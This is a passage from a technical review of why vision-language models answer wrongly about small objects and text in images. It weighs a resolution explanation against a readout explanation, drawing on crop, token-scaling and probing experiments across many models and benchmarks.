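Without a crop, every model was less accurate on small text than on large text, by 24 percentage points for BLIP-2 and 3 for GPT-4o. The crop raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 30.6 points on small text and 6.3 on large text. Because the crop enlarged the text without changing the question, Zhang and colleagues concluded that small size causes errors.

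After cropping, four of the five models did better on originally small text than on originally large text, by 13 points in LLaVA-1.5's case. Qwen-VL scored nearly the same on both. A crop makes text of any original size fill much of the view, so if the groups differed only in size, their accuracies should have been similar after cropping. The questions about large text must be harder for some other reason, perhaps because the answers are longer. If so, the comparison of full images understates how much small size reduces accuracy.

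The groups also differ in how much other text the images contain, and this difference has the opposite effect. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, divided TextVQA into five equal groups by the size of the answer text. Images in the smallest group contained an average of 14.9 other pieces of text, compared with 7.6 in the largest. A model therefore has more text to choose from when the answer is small, which may explain part of the low accuracy on small text.

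Besides making the answer larger, the crop removed competing text and gave the answer more visual tokens, which probably increased its share of the attention. It also showed the model where to look. TextVQA images have about a million pixels, roughly nine times as many as LLaVA-1.5's input, so a crop from the original image could restore detail that resizing had removed. If the gain came only from showing the model where to look, the full image's visual tokens would have been sufficient, and the readout account would explain the errors. Cropping doesn't correct every error, because a strong language prior can outweigh even a clear view.

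### Experiments that separate the effects of a crop

Zhang, Hu and colleagues separated detail from size using strings of digits on a white background. They first varied the detail by shrinking the digits and enlarging them back to their original size, which blurred them. In all five models, accuracy rose steeply until the digits were sampled at a font size of 8, about where people can read them, and then levelled off. They then held the detail at that level and enlarged the digits by up to 5.5 times. Most of the models improved, although enlargement adds no information. Qwen-VL-Chat, whose training included about 25 million text-reading examples, did not need the enlargement, so training can lower the size at which a model can read.

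Other content in an image can affect accuracy even when the object itself does not change. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) replaced everything irrelevant to the question with white in a set of high-resolution photographs, and every model they tested became more accurate. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) pasted irrelevant objects into images, and accuracy fell in all four models as those objects were made larger. Shi and colleagues held the number of tokens per object fixed and added more objects to find. Qwen3-VL located both objects when there were two but only 22% of them when there were 96.

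Such results led some researchers to doubt that zooming works by adding detail. As Ge and colleagues summarise it, *HiDe* (2025) attributes the benefit mainly to removing the background, because masking it at a fixed resolution raised accuracy while enlarging the whole image did not.

Ge and colleagues then tested the competing explanations on the same errors. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions: V*, about small objects in large photographs; ZoomBench, which includes counting; and TextVQA. They collected questions that a model answered wrongly from the full image but correctly after receiving a full-detail crop of the right region, excluding cases in which a crop of a random region also fixed the answer. For each remaining error, they varied only the second view.

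For V* and ZoomBench, the table shows the percentage of these errors that each second view fixed when the first view had at most half the pixels of the original. The figures in brackets are for a random region of the same size.

| Second view | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The region's original visual tokens, repeated after the full image | 4 (1) | 9 (4) | 8 (1) |
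| The region's original visual tokens alone | 13 (7) | 21 (14) | 25 (14) |
| The image with everything outside the region masked | 23 (9) | 38 (15) | 32 (15) |
| A crop of the resized image, not enlarged | 20 (2) | 27 (4) | 21 (2) |
| The same crop, enlarged | 67 (1) | 65 (2) | 74 (2) |

The crop that was not enlarged already showed the model where to look and let it encode the region without its surroundings, but this fixed only 20% to 27% of the errors. Enlarging the crop fixed 65% to 74%. Both crops came from the resized image the model had already received, so enlarging added no new detail and only spread the same detail over more visual tokens. A longer input cannot explain the difference in InternVL3, because a small crop took up one tile of 256 tokens whether or not it was enlarged, and enlarging it only filled more of that tile.

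In most of these errors, therefore, resizing had not erased the answer. In many, the pixels contained enough detail, but the encoder and connector had packed it into too few tokens for the model to use. This fits the resolution account, which concerns what the visual tokens encode, but does not prove it, because the original tokens might have contained the answer in a form that the language model could not read. A probe could test that possibility, but Ge and colleagues did not examine internal states. They did find some clear failures of readout. When the first view had 17 times fewer pixels than the original, the original visual tokens alone fixed 4% to 19% of the errors, depending on the model and the questions.

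### When new pixels are necessary

Missing pixels matter more when the image has been shrunk more. Ge and colleagues found that with 17 times fewer pixels, or about 4 times fewer per side, 23% of the errors on V*, 41% on ZoomBench and 50% on TextVQA could be fixed only with new pixels. With 4 times fewer pixels, the shares fell to 12%, 23% and 23%. Each halving of the pixel count multiplied the odds that an error needed new pixels by 1.5 to 1.6. Near full resolution, removing the background or reusing the original tokens was enough to fix most errors on V*. This helps reconcile the earlier studies, which used different resolutions.

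These shares are upper limits, because the standard enlargement was not always the best one. When the researchers tried a range of enlargements, 68% to 94% of the errors at the greatest reduction needed no new pixels. Enlargement kept helping until objects were 6 to 12 times their starting size per side. Even full-detail crops fixed 8 to 27 percentage points more errors when enlarged beyond their original size.

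For text, however, enlarging the pixels the model had already seen fixed only 49% to 56% of the errors, while full-detail crops fixed about 90%. Enlargement stopped helping at about 4 times the original size, and going further made the results worse. Letters depend on fine strokes, and once resizing has merged those strokes, enlarging the result cannot separate them. So LLaVA-1.5's large gain in the TextVQA experiment probably did include some benefit from restored pixels.

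The researchers studied only errors that a crop could fix, so their percentages do not apply to all wrong answers. They also supplied the correct region, but finding it is a separate problem for many small objects. With 17 times fewer pixels, the models' own guesses at the region covered the target on only 19% to 62% of questions. When the researchers used those guesses, 33% to 78% of the errors remained under all the second views.

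Vohra and Xu avoided giving away the location by sending an overview of the photograph with all of its tiles. They asked 601 questions about small details in large photographs. On the 297 photographs that Claude shrinks, tiles raised accuracy by 16.8 points for Haiku and 17.2 for Sonnet. On the 304 that Claude receives at full size, tiles still added 12.2 and 5.3 points, even though they contained no new pixels. Vohra and Xu suggest that tiles help because the object fills more of a tile than of the whole photograph. Sonnet gained much more on the shrunken photographs, which is consistent with lost pixels being its bigger problem, although the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty.

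The size at which an object becomes too small, measured in tokens, varies between models. On simple test images, Shi and colleagues found that the width at which a model located half the targets ranged from under 0.3 tokens to 1.28. Gemini 3.8 needed targets 0.76 tokens wide to reach 90% recall and precision, while Gemini 4 needed only 0.29, although both used 1,090 tokens per image. Google does not publish how many pixels each token covers, so Gemini 4's tokens may draw on a sharper image. If they do not, Gemini 4 must encode the image better or make better use of its tokens, and some of the objects Gemini 3.8 missed were large enough in tokens to be located.

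## Do more pixels and more visual tokens remove the errors?

If a model misreads small objects because too few visual tokens cover them, a larger image with more tokens should help. It often does, by as much as 42 percentage points on one benchmark. But on about a third of the questions in four high-resolution benchmarks, open models stay below 20% accuracy on average, and larger images and larger language models hardly change this.

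### How models gain resolution

Tiling is one way to give a model more pixels and visual tokens. Zhao and colleagues describe how InternVL, an open model family, does it. Software picks a grid of up to 12 tiles whose shape best matches the image, resizes the image to fill the grid, and cuts it into tiles 448 pixels on a side. The encoder processes each tile separately and turns it into 256 visual tokens. The model also receives a small copy of the whole image as an extra tile, so the maximum is 13 × 256 = 3,328 tokens.

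A larger image often adds no tokens, because the grid depends mainly on the image's shape. When Zhao and colleagues raised the long side from 224 to 2,048 pixels, the number of tiles stayed the same for 70% of questions. The software had enlarged the small image to fill the same grid.

Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL instead use native dynamic resolution. They process the whole image at or near its own size, so the number of tokens scales with the image's area. Over the same range of sizes, their token counts grew 34- to 88-fold. Native resolution requires an encoder that accepts images of any size. The original Qwen-VL resized every image to 448 by 448 pixels. Qwen2-VL encoded each patch's row and column in a way that works for a grid of any size, and Qwen2.5-VL then introduced a new encoder trained from scratch.

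Token merging, by contrast, reduces the number of visual tokens. Muse Glimmer applies it to each 2-by-2 block, and the Flash versions of InternVL3.5 adjust how strongly they merge for each image.

### What resolution costs

Scaling each side of an image by a factor a multiplies its area, and so its number of visual tokens, by a². Attention compares pairs of tokens, so the computation it needs grows by a factor of about a⁴. Qwen3-VL turns a square image 896 pixels on a side into 784 tokens, which form about 0.6 million pairs. Doubling the side to 1,792 pixels gives 4 times the tokens (3,136) and 16 times the pairs (about 9.8 million).

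The rest of the language model's work grows more slowly. Zhao and colleagues estimate it as

cost ≈ 2 · P · (R + T)

where P is the number of parameters in the language model, R the number of visual tokens and T the number of other tokens in the prompt. With T = 100, the larger image costs about 3.7 times as much as the smaller one by this formula.

Developers limit this computation in several ways. A tiled encoder compares patches only within a tile, so its attention computation grows in proportion to the number of tiles. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder similarly restricts most comparisons to small windows. The language model still receives all the tokens, so tiled models also cap the number of tiles. *CARES* (2025) notes that the token counts of tiled models level off at this cap, while Qwen2.5-VL's keep growing with the image's area.

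### What each account predicts

Suppose researchers show a model the same photographs at several sizes and change nothing else. If the resolution account is right, accuracy on questions about small details should rise with size, then level off once the tokens represent those details well enough. Accuracy on questions about large objects should improve little or not at all.

The readout account seems to predict no gain from more pixels or visual tokens, because the evidence is already encoded. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reaches nearly the same conclusion. It finds that models encode visual facts that they then get wrong in their answers, and infers that higher resolution would only strengthen the encoding, since the bottleneck comes later.

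A sharper image can correct an answer by strengthening evidence that the visual tokens already contained, so a gain from resolution doesn't show that the evidence was missing before. The margin is the score of the answer that the image supports minus the score of the answer that the language prior favours. If the prior gives "green" a lead of 2 and the visual tokens add 1 to "red", the margin is −1 and the model answers "green", even though a probe might recover "red" from the tokens. If a sharper image raises the visual contribution to 3, the margin becomes +1 and the model correctly answers "red".

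Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, measured how much a model can gain from evidence it has already encoded. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 499 computer-generated scenes containing small objects. Giving the model an enlarged crop of the right object raised accuracy by 27.7 points. Letting it encode the full scene and then deleting every visual token outside the object's box added no detail but still raised accuracy by 16.8 points. In many of those scenes, the original tokens held enough information, but the model did not use it when the other tokens were present.

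The result did not hold for real photographs. On V*, keeping only the tokens in the box lowered the same model's accuracy by 9.9 points, probably because the area around the box also helps answer the question.

### Sweeps with the same language model

Zhao and colleagues varied only the number of visual tokens in two 8-billion-parameter models. They raised the limit from 1 to 36 tiles for InternVL3.5 and from 64 to 16,384 tokens for Qwen3-VL. The table shows the accuracy gain, in percentage points, from the lowest to the highest setting.

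| Benchmark | Main difficulty | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* | Tiny details in crowded scenes | 30.4 | 42.4 |
| HR-Bench | Details in 4K photographs | 14.0 | 30.0 |
| MME-RealWorld | Text, charts, aerial, street and surveillance images | 7.0 | 17.0 |
| TreeBench | Relations between small objects in clutter | 8.0 | 10.0 |

The largest gains came on V*, where the answer usually depends on one or two small objects. The other rows are based on 100 questions each, and the gains of 14 points or less were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

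More tokens might help simply because they give the model more positions to compute with. To test this, the researchers shrank each photograph to 224 pixels on its long side and enlarged it back to its original size, which removed detail without reducing the number of tokens. As the number of tokens increased, InternVL3.5's accuracy on V* rose from 46.1% to 52.9% on these photographs and from 53.4% to 83.8% on the intact ones. So the extra tokens helped mainly when they had extra detail to encode.

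Ge and colleagues found that enlarging a crop fixed most errors without adding detail. Their result probably differs from this one because they removed a smaller share of the pixels. V* photographs are about 2,250 pixels wide, so shrinking them to 224 removes about 99% of the pixels. Ge and colleagues removed at most 94%, and sometimes only half in the experiment where enlargement worked best.

Results for large objects match the resolution account's prediction. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 30 images, each with a large digit and a coloured shape. Accuracy was 100% at all four resolution settings, although the longest prompt had 4.8 times as many tokens as the shortest.

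For text, accuracy depends on how many pixels each word gets. *Text or Pixels?* (2025) tested whether models could find a fact in a long passage printed as an image. They could when an image of 750 by 1,000 pixels held 2,500 tokens of text, or 300 pixels per text token. Accuracy fell substantially when an image of 600 by 1,000 pixels held 3,000 tokens, or 200 pixels per token.

### Where the curve flattens

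Zhao and colleagues also tested 26 InternVL and Qwen models at long sides from 224 to 4,096 pixels. They fitted the share of wrong answers with

L = e + A / N^α + B / R^β

where N is the size of the language model and R the number of visual tokens. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The floor, e, is the error that would remain if both N and R grew without limit.

For the Qwen models, the median β was 0.17. Doubling each side of the image gives 4 times as many tokens, which multiplies the last term by 4^(−0.17) ≈ 0.79. This removes about a fifth of the error that depends on the number of tokens, but attention takes 16 times as much compute.

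Adding tokens helps more on V*, but the returns still diminish. On the curve for Qwen3-VL, going from 71 to 284 tokens removes about 20 points of error, going from 284 to 1,135 removes 13, and quadrupling the count again would remove 8. The curve flattens gradually, but each object could still have a sharp threshold, like the one in Vohra and Xu's eye exam, because a benchmark averages over objects of many sizes.

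In some sweeps, adding visual tokens raises accuracy only up to a point. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, accuracy rose as the number of tokens increased from 128, then levelled off and dipped slightly at 2,048.

The equation describes InternVL less well. On V*, its token count barely changed with image size, so the fit explained only 51% to 59% of the variation in error. Replacing the number of tokens with the number of pixels that reached the encoder's grid raised this to at least 94%. Token counts are therefore a poor measure of resolution in models that enlarge small images to fill a fixed grid.

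### Errors that remain

Zhao and colleagues sorted the questions by the skill they require and fitted the equation again to see which errors remain at higher resolution. The table shows the average floor for each skill across different kinds of scene.

| Skill | Error that remains (%) |
|---|---|
| Reading text | 0.1 |
| Identifying objects | 4.4 |
| Spatial relations | 21.3 |
| Reasoning about the scene | 22.8 |
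| Counting | 25.0 |
| Recognising attributes | 43.2 |

Text reading fits the resolution account well, since its errors should almost disappear with enough tokens and a large enough model. The error floor for attributes, such as colour, is surprising because many of these questions concern single small objects, which ought to benefit from resolution. However, the floors are extrapolated from images of at most 2,048 pixels on the long side, and they depend on skill labels assigned by GPT-4o-mini. The floors also vary greatly between scenes. For counting, the floor was 54% in driving scenes, more than twice the average.

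The researchers then followed each question across all sizes in a model series. In 30.7% of cases, average accuracy was below 20%. Questions below 20% on half of the settings had only 7% to 9% accuracy on the other half. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the models were consistently choosing a wrong option.

A strong language prior, a misleading detail or a mistake in the answer key could cause this. Blurred evidence alone should produce answers closer to guessing, unless the model also has a bias. These questions are therefore a promising place to look for readout failures, though accuracy alone is not enough to identify them.

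Scaling still changed the probability of the correct option in many of the cases that "stay wrong". Between the lowest and highest quarters of the settings, that probability rose by more than 5 points in 32% of these cases and fell by more than 5 points in 28%. Only about a tenth of all cases had poor results at the highest settings and barely responded to scaling.

### High-resolution tests in 2026

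The best systems score close to the maximum on the older benchmarks. *PixelEyes* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares several models on V* and on HR-Bench at 4K and 8K resolution. It also introduces Pinpoint-Bench, a harder set of 433 questions about very small targets. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | Pinpoint-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 84.82 | 89.25 | 85.50 | 42.26 |
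| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.39 | 78.88 | 74.63 | 49.88 |
| Mini-o3 (7B) | 85.34 | 71.75 | 67.50 | 44.34 |
| PixelEyes-8B | 94.24 | 85.00 | 83.15 | 55.20 |

Newer small models have caught up with larger ones. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-4B scored 84.8% on V* and 84.0% on HR-Bench 4K, but only 49.6% on TreeBench, where questions often involve several objects.

Late-2026 models show the same division between skills on broader tests. *ViRA* (2026) reports results for Qwen3.8-27B on a smaller version of MME-RealWorld at the highest resolution tested. On perception questions, the model scored 92.4% for reading text and 89.0% for diagrams and tables, but 50.0% for driving scenes and 39.8% for surveillance images. A zoom tool raised the surveillance score to 45.8% but lowered the aerial-image score from 60.7% to 53.3%.

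Training can remove some of the remaining errors. ViRA-9B, a model trained to use a zoom tool well, scored 15.4 points higher on surveillance images than Qwen3.5-9B with the same tool. So some of the errors must come from how a model decides where to zoom or how it uses the result.

Counting remains hard even for leading proprietary models. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on fine distinctions within a grid but 27.5% on counting. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) reports that on PerceptionBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.7% on locating objects and 55.9% on fine-grained recognition, while Claude Fable 5 scored 70.4% and 51.6%. The locating and recognition scores come from different questions, so they do not show how often a model located an object and then failed to recognise it.

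### Finding the target and still answering wrongly

Pinpoint-Bench does measure this for individual questions. Its photographs average 5,500 by 3,516 pixels, and the target covers an average of 0.07% of the image. If the image were shrunk to one megapixel, a target of that size would cover about 26 by 26 pixels, or roughly one visual token in Qwen2.5-VL. The questions don't indicate where the target is.

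Gong and colleagues tested agents that repeatedly crop the photograph before answering. They counted a target as found if any crop contained at least one of its pixels. Mini-o3 found 78.5% of the targets but answered only 44.3% of the questions correctly. So it found the target and still answered wrongly on at least 34.2% of the questions (78.5 − 44.3). The share may be higher, because Mini-o3 may have answered some questions correctly without finding the target. Another agent, DeepEyes, found 20.8% of the targets but answered 39.7% of the questions correctly.

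The researchers call this gap inattentional blindness, a term from psychology for failing to notice something in plain view. But their definition of "found" is very loose. A crop of half the photograph would count, although the software might then shrink it until the target was unreadable. A crop that included only the target's edge would also count. Many of these errors could therefore be failures of resolution.

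Gong and colleagues' agent, PixelEyes, crops more tightly. A language model chooses a region and describes the target, and a separate segmentation model outlines that target. The software then cuts out the object with a small border. If the segmentation model finds nothing, the agent moves to another region.

PixelEyes-8B found slightly fewer targets than Mini-o3 (74.8%), but its answer accuracy was 10.9 points higher. Tighter crops probably helped by giving the target more tokens and removing distractions. PixelEyes-8B's base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, also matters, since it already beat Mini-o3 without a cropping agent.

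### Hidden figures that appear when the image shrinks

More detail can also make recognition worse. Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, used an image generator to hide words and objects in 112 pictures of ordinary scenes. For example, the light and dark areas of a park might form a word, which people can see by stepping back or squinting.

None of the 11 models tested, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised more than 5.4% of the hidden words or objects when asked what the full-size pictures contained. Even when the question named the hidden content, the highest score was 10.7%. The models recognised 91% to 100% once the pictures were shrunk to between 32 and 128 pixels.

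Shrinking the image cannot add information about the hidden figure, so the full-size pixels must already have contained it. Li and colleagues argue that fine texture produces many redundant visual tokens, which obscure the larger pattern. But LLaVA-1.5 always produces 576 tokens, and shrinking still raised its accuracy on hidden words from 0% to 91.1%, which suggests that the number of tokens is not the main problem. Shrinking changed the content of the tokens by averaging away the texture.

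This shows that sharper images do not always give better answers, but it is consistent with both accounts. The encoder may have represented the leaves and paths but discarded the overall shape, or the shape may have been present across many tokens and the language model failed to assemble it. Telling which happened would require probing the full-size image's tokens.

### Answers that survive the loss of most visual tokens

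Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing without Looking* that models could lose most of their visual tokens with little effect on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. They deleted tokens at random after the encoder and connector had produced them. With 75% of the tokens gone, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about 3 percentage points, much less than we would expect if resolution matters so much. Two larger models did slightly better with 25% of the tokens gone than with all of them, but with 300 questions a difference of a point or two could easily be chance.

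The object's size probably explains much of this. If a random 75% of tokens disappear, the chance of losing all n tokens that cover an object is about 0.75ⁿ, which is 42% for 3 tokens and about 1 in 5,600 for 30. Recognising that a picture contains a car also takes less detail than reading its number plate. The encoder has already mixed information between patches, as Lan and colleagues point out, so the surviving tokens may describe parts of the image whose own tokens are gone. Models can also answer some of these questions from the rest of the scene, and often still do when the object is blacked out.

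Random deletion therefore shows that many tokens are redundant for coarse questions, but it is weak evidence about small details. The effect of removing tokens also depends on the form of the answer. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) removed all the visual tokens partway through the language model. Removing them at earlier layers reduced the accuracy of one-word answers only gradually, but captions became much worse unless the tokens remained until the later layers.

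## Can the right answer be read from inside a model that gives the wrong one?

Probes can show what a model had already encoded when it answered wrongly. Resolution experiments don't show this, because they change what the visual tokens encode. If a simple readout recovers the right answer from the model's internal states, those states were not too coarse for that question. Several studies have found such cases, mostly in questions about whole objects and patterns rather than small details.

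### Reading the encoder directly

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compares vision-language models with their own vision encoders on six tasks that need no outside knowledge. In the depth task, the model has to say which of two boxed objects is closer to the camera. In three other tasks, it has to say which of four marked points in a second image matches a marked point in the first. The match is the same spot in the same scene in low-level matching, the same part of a different animal or car in semantic correspondence, and a part with the same function, such as a handle, in object affordance. In the last two tasks, the model has to say which picture shows a different object from the others and which of two paintings matches a third in style.

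To get answers from an encoder alone, the researchers used simple comparisons. For the matching tasks, they took the encoder's feature vectors at the marked points and chose the option with the highest cosine similarity to the reference:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| · |v|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The odd-one-out and style tasks used similar comparisons. Only the depth task needed training, because a small network had to learn to turn the encoder's features into a depth map.

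They applied this to four models with the same language model but different encoders. The table shows accuracy in percent for two of them.

| Task | Guessing | DINOv2, readout | DINOv2, full model | CLIP, readout | CLIP, full model | CLIP, full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Semantic correspondence | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
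| Object affordance | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Depth | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| Art style | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
| Odd object out | 32.5 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

The readout beat the full model in every row, and on most tasks the full model did little better with the image than with a blank one. But on object affordance, the readout from CLIP scored only slightly above guessing and the one from a third encoder, SigLIP, scored 24.8%, so there is little sign that those two encoders captured the answer.

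The researchers then looked for where the failure occurs. The same readouts still worked after the connector and through most layers of the language model, although some fell sharply in the last layer. Adding up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt, trained on 1,000 examples of each task, helped only slightly, so rewording the prompt did not seem to be the solution. Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples per task, with 16.7 million trainable parameters each time. Tuning the language model gave the largest gain on most tasks.

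This last result is strong evidence for the readout account, because tuning the language model leaves the visual tokens at its input unchanged. If the tuned model uses the image better on new questions, the information must already have been in those tokens. Some of the gain may have come from another source, though. The original models strongly favoured certain answer letters. Fu and colleagues measured this as

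distance = ½ · Σ |p(letter) − q(letter)|

where p is how often the model chose a letter and q how often that letter was correct. On object affordance, the distance fell from 0.521 to 0.190 after they tuned the language model, compared with 0.391 for the connector and 0.593 for the encoder. A model that guessed letters at the right frequencies would have a distance near zero without using the image at all.

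The gap may also be overstated for two other reasons. First, according to Fu and colleagues, these four models combine a pretrained encoder with a pretrained language model, both kept frozen, and only the connector between them was trained, so the language models could not adapt to visual features. However, the readouts also beat the answers of Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose encoders were trained along with the rest of the model. Second, the full models received several pictures stitched into one padded image, which may have lost detail. But three models that accept separate images still scored only 32.0% to 43.0% on the odd-one-out task.

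Newer models may have narrowed the gap. In Zhang's 2026 experiments, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 77.0% of low-level matching questions correctly. The photographs came from the same collection as Fu and colleagues', but the questions were different.

### What attention can copy from the image

An encoder may hold information in a form that the language model cannot use to answer the question. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, therefore probed the value vectors at the visual tokens. An attention head copies these vectors, which they call image value tokens, when it reads from the image. A model stores them, along with the keys, in a key-value cache so it doesn't have to recompute them for later positions.

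Four of the six tasks involved outlining objects, and the other two involved matching points between photographs or following an object through a video. Most of the readouts needed no training. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the best image value tokens beat the connector's output on all six tasks. When matching object parts between photographs, the readout found 46.1% of the points from the value tokens, compared with 36.9% from the connector's output. The language model had therefore made existing information easier to read. The comparison somewhat favors the value tokens, because their reported score is the best from any head and layer.

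The information became easier to read in the early and middle layers, then harder in later ones. Performance on outlining objects rose gradually to a peak at layers 14 and 15, then dropped steeply. Performance on matching rose in layers 7 to 10, then declined steadily. Liu, Kamath and colleagues suggest that later layers shift to producing text.

Some of the loss happened in the vision encoder. LLaVA-OneVision's developers started with SigLIP and trained it further with the rest of the model. The original SigLIP beat the retrained encoder's output on all six tasks, and even beat the best value tokens on three of the outlining tasks. Training the model to answer questions seems to have made its visual features less precise.

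Average scores cannot show whether the readout succeeds on the same questions that the model gets wrong, so the researchers checked each question individually for three tasks. The table shows the percentage of questions in each group.

| Outcome | Matching object parts (4 options) | Art style (2 options) | Visual similarity (2 options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 36.0 | 53.8 | 79.3 |
| Model wrong, value tokens right | 7.5 | 33.3 | 18.5 |
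| Both wrong | 56.5 | 12.9 | 2.2 |

The value tokens gave the right answer for 72% of the model's errors on art style (33.3 / 46.2) and 89% on visual similarity. With two options, though, a coin toss would be right on half of them. Suppose the value tokens determine the answer for a share k of the errors and the readout guesses on the rest. Then for art style

k + (1 − k) / 2 = 0.72

which gives k ≈ 0.44. The same calculation gives about 0.79 for visual similarity. These are still large shares.

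On matching object parts, by contrast, the value tokens were right on only 12% of the model's errors, less than the 25% expected from guessing. The readout and the model mostly failed on the same questions. Either the value tokens did not represent the parts well enough or a simple similarity comparison could not extract the match. The overall scores, 41% for the value tokens and 36% for the model, do not reveal this overlap.

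Liu, Kamath and colleagues also found that some visual tokens, whose keys barely changed from one image to another, made the model's answers worse. When the researchers stopped the question's tokens from attending to these visual tokens in the last ten layers, the model's score on POPE, the object-presence benchmark, rose from 78.1 to 81.2. The image and its encoding stayed the same, so at least a few errors came from how the model used the encoding.

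### Counting stones on a Go board

Counting separates seeing from answering more clearly, because a researcher can check every object. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) considered three possible bottlenecks: the encoder might fail to distinguish individual objects, the language model might not retain how many there are, or the language model might represent the quantity but fail to turn it into the right number word.

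Researchers trained a very small vision-language model from scratch to count the black stones in pictures of Go boards. Each stone was exactly the size of one image patch. The number of white stones varied independently enough that the model could not infer the count from how full the board was. The model learned to count up to 99 characters in text, but its training boards had at most 49 black stones.

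The model's accuracy was 100% on boards with up to 49 stones and 0% on boards with 50 or more, although it could count up to 99 characters in text. It wrote numbers one digit at a time, so the failure was not due to a missing token for "75". Its wrong answers clustered around 49, 5 and 6, and sometimes it wrote nothing.

The researchers trained a linear probe to detect whether a visual token contained a black stone, again using only boards with up to 49. They then added up its outputs:

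hidden number = f(z₁) + f(z₂) + … + f(z₃₆₁)

Here zᵢ is the vector for one of the board's 361 positions, and f gives 1 for a black stone and 0 otherwise. The total stayed correct up to 120 stones, which rules out the first bottleneck, coarse visual tokens, for these boards.

To test the second bottleneck, Pang and colleagues asked the model whether a board and a list of characters contained the same number of items. It was right more than 70% of the time for boards with 50 to 99 stones, compared with 50% for guessing, although accuracy declined within this range. So the model had some information about quantities it could not name. They conclude that the third bottleneck is responsible. Consistent with this, the attention heads that mattered for counting stones did not overlap with those that mattered for counting characters in about 74% of cases.

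The probe shows that the visual tokens contained information about every stone, but not that any state in the model contained the total, as the phrase "hidden number" suggests. The researchers did the addition themselves, outside the model, and a short program that checked the colour of each square could get the same total from the raw pixels. The comparison task is better evidence that the model contained the total, but its results were far from perfect. The model may have failed to compute an exact count rather than failed to express one. Either would be a failure of readout, not resolution.

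Unlike most probing studies, this one also tested whether the model used what the probe detected. When the researchers hid the tokens of one to three stones from attention, the model's answer nearly always fell by exactly that number. With five stones hidden, it fell by exactly five about three quarters of the time. The researchers could run this test only on boards within the trained range, where the model already counted correctly.

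A large pretrained model failed with far fewer stones. Pang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-32B smaller boards with up to 20 black stones, each filling one visual token. Its accuracy began to drop above about five stones and was close to zero by 15, but the probe's total was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. Probes remained more than 99% accurate through the first 40 layers of the language model and became slightly less accurate in the last 20. The researchers chose this model because the other open models they tried could not count reliably even below ten, so the result may not hold for other models.

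### Weak features that the language model repairs

These studies present the language model as the part that wastes good visual information. It can also do the reverse. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, tested whether visual tokens identified parts of objects, such as a cat's ear. They applied the logit lens to the tokens covering the part and scored the rank of the correct word:

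score = 1 − log(rank) / log(vocabulary size)

With a vocabulary of 32,000, a word ranked first scores 1 and a word ranked eighth scores 0.8. The larger models tested, which all used CLIP, averaged 0.8 or more.

The researchers then stopped the tokens covering the part from reading the rest of the image. Blocking this only in the language model made little difference, so CLIP had already supplied most of the needed context. Blocking it in both models lowered the score sharply. When they blocked it only in CLIP, the score started low but largely recovered in the language model's layers, as the language model rebuilt the missing context from the surrounding visual tokens.

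A poor probe result at the encoder therefore doesn't prove that the answer is lost, because the model may recover it later from other tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the language model fully made up for blocking the last 6 of CLIP's 24 layers, but blocking the last 18 did about as much lasting harm as blocking all of them. Takishita and colleagues attribute the unrecoverable part to CLIP's first six layers, but their results better support attributing it to the middle layers, since leaving the first six intact made almost no difference.

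Other comparisons also give mixed results. *Blinded by Language* reports that models did 10% to 15% worse than their own encoders at recognising objects but considerably better at counting and at relations between objects. The counting result seems to contradict the Go-board study, but how well a readout counts may depend heavily on whether the researchers add up the objects themselves.

*Lost in Read-out* (2026) shows that a probe's advantage over a model's answers can depend heavily on the dataset. It compares judgements of image quality using rank correlation, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly. On the KonIQ dataset, a probe of the encoder reached 0.905 in Gemma 4 E2B, while the model's answers reached 0.538. In Qwen3.5-27B the figures were 0.913 and 0.787. But on another dataset, KADID, the probes trained on KonIQ never did significantly better than the Qwen models' answers,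 and for two smaller Qwen models they did significantly worse. Part of a probe's advantage can therefore come from learning patterns specific to one dataset.

### What a probe result needs before it counts

To check whether a probe has merely memorised its training examples, researchers retrain it on shuffled labels, which is called a control task, and calculate its selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy with real labels − accuracy with shuffled labels

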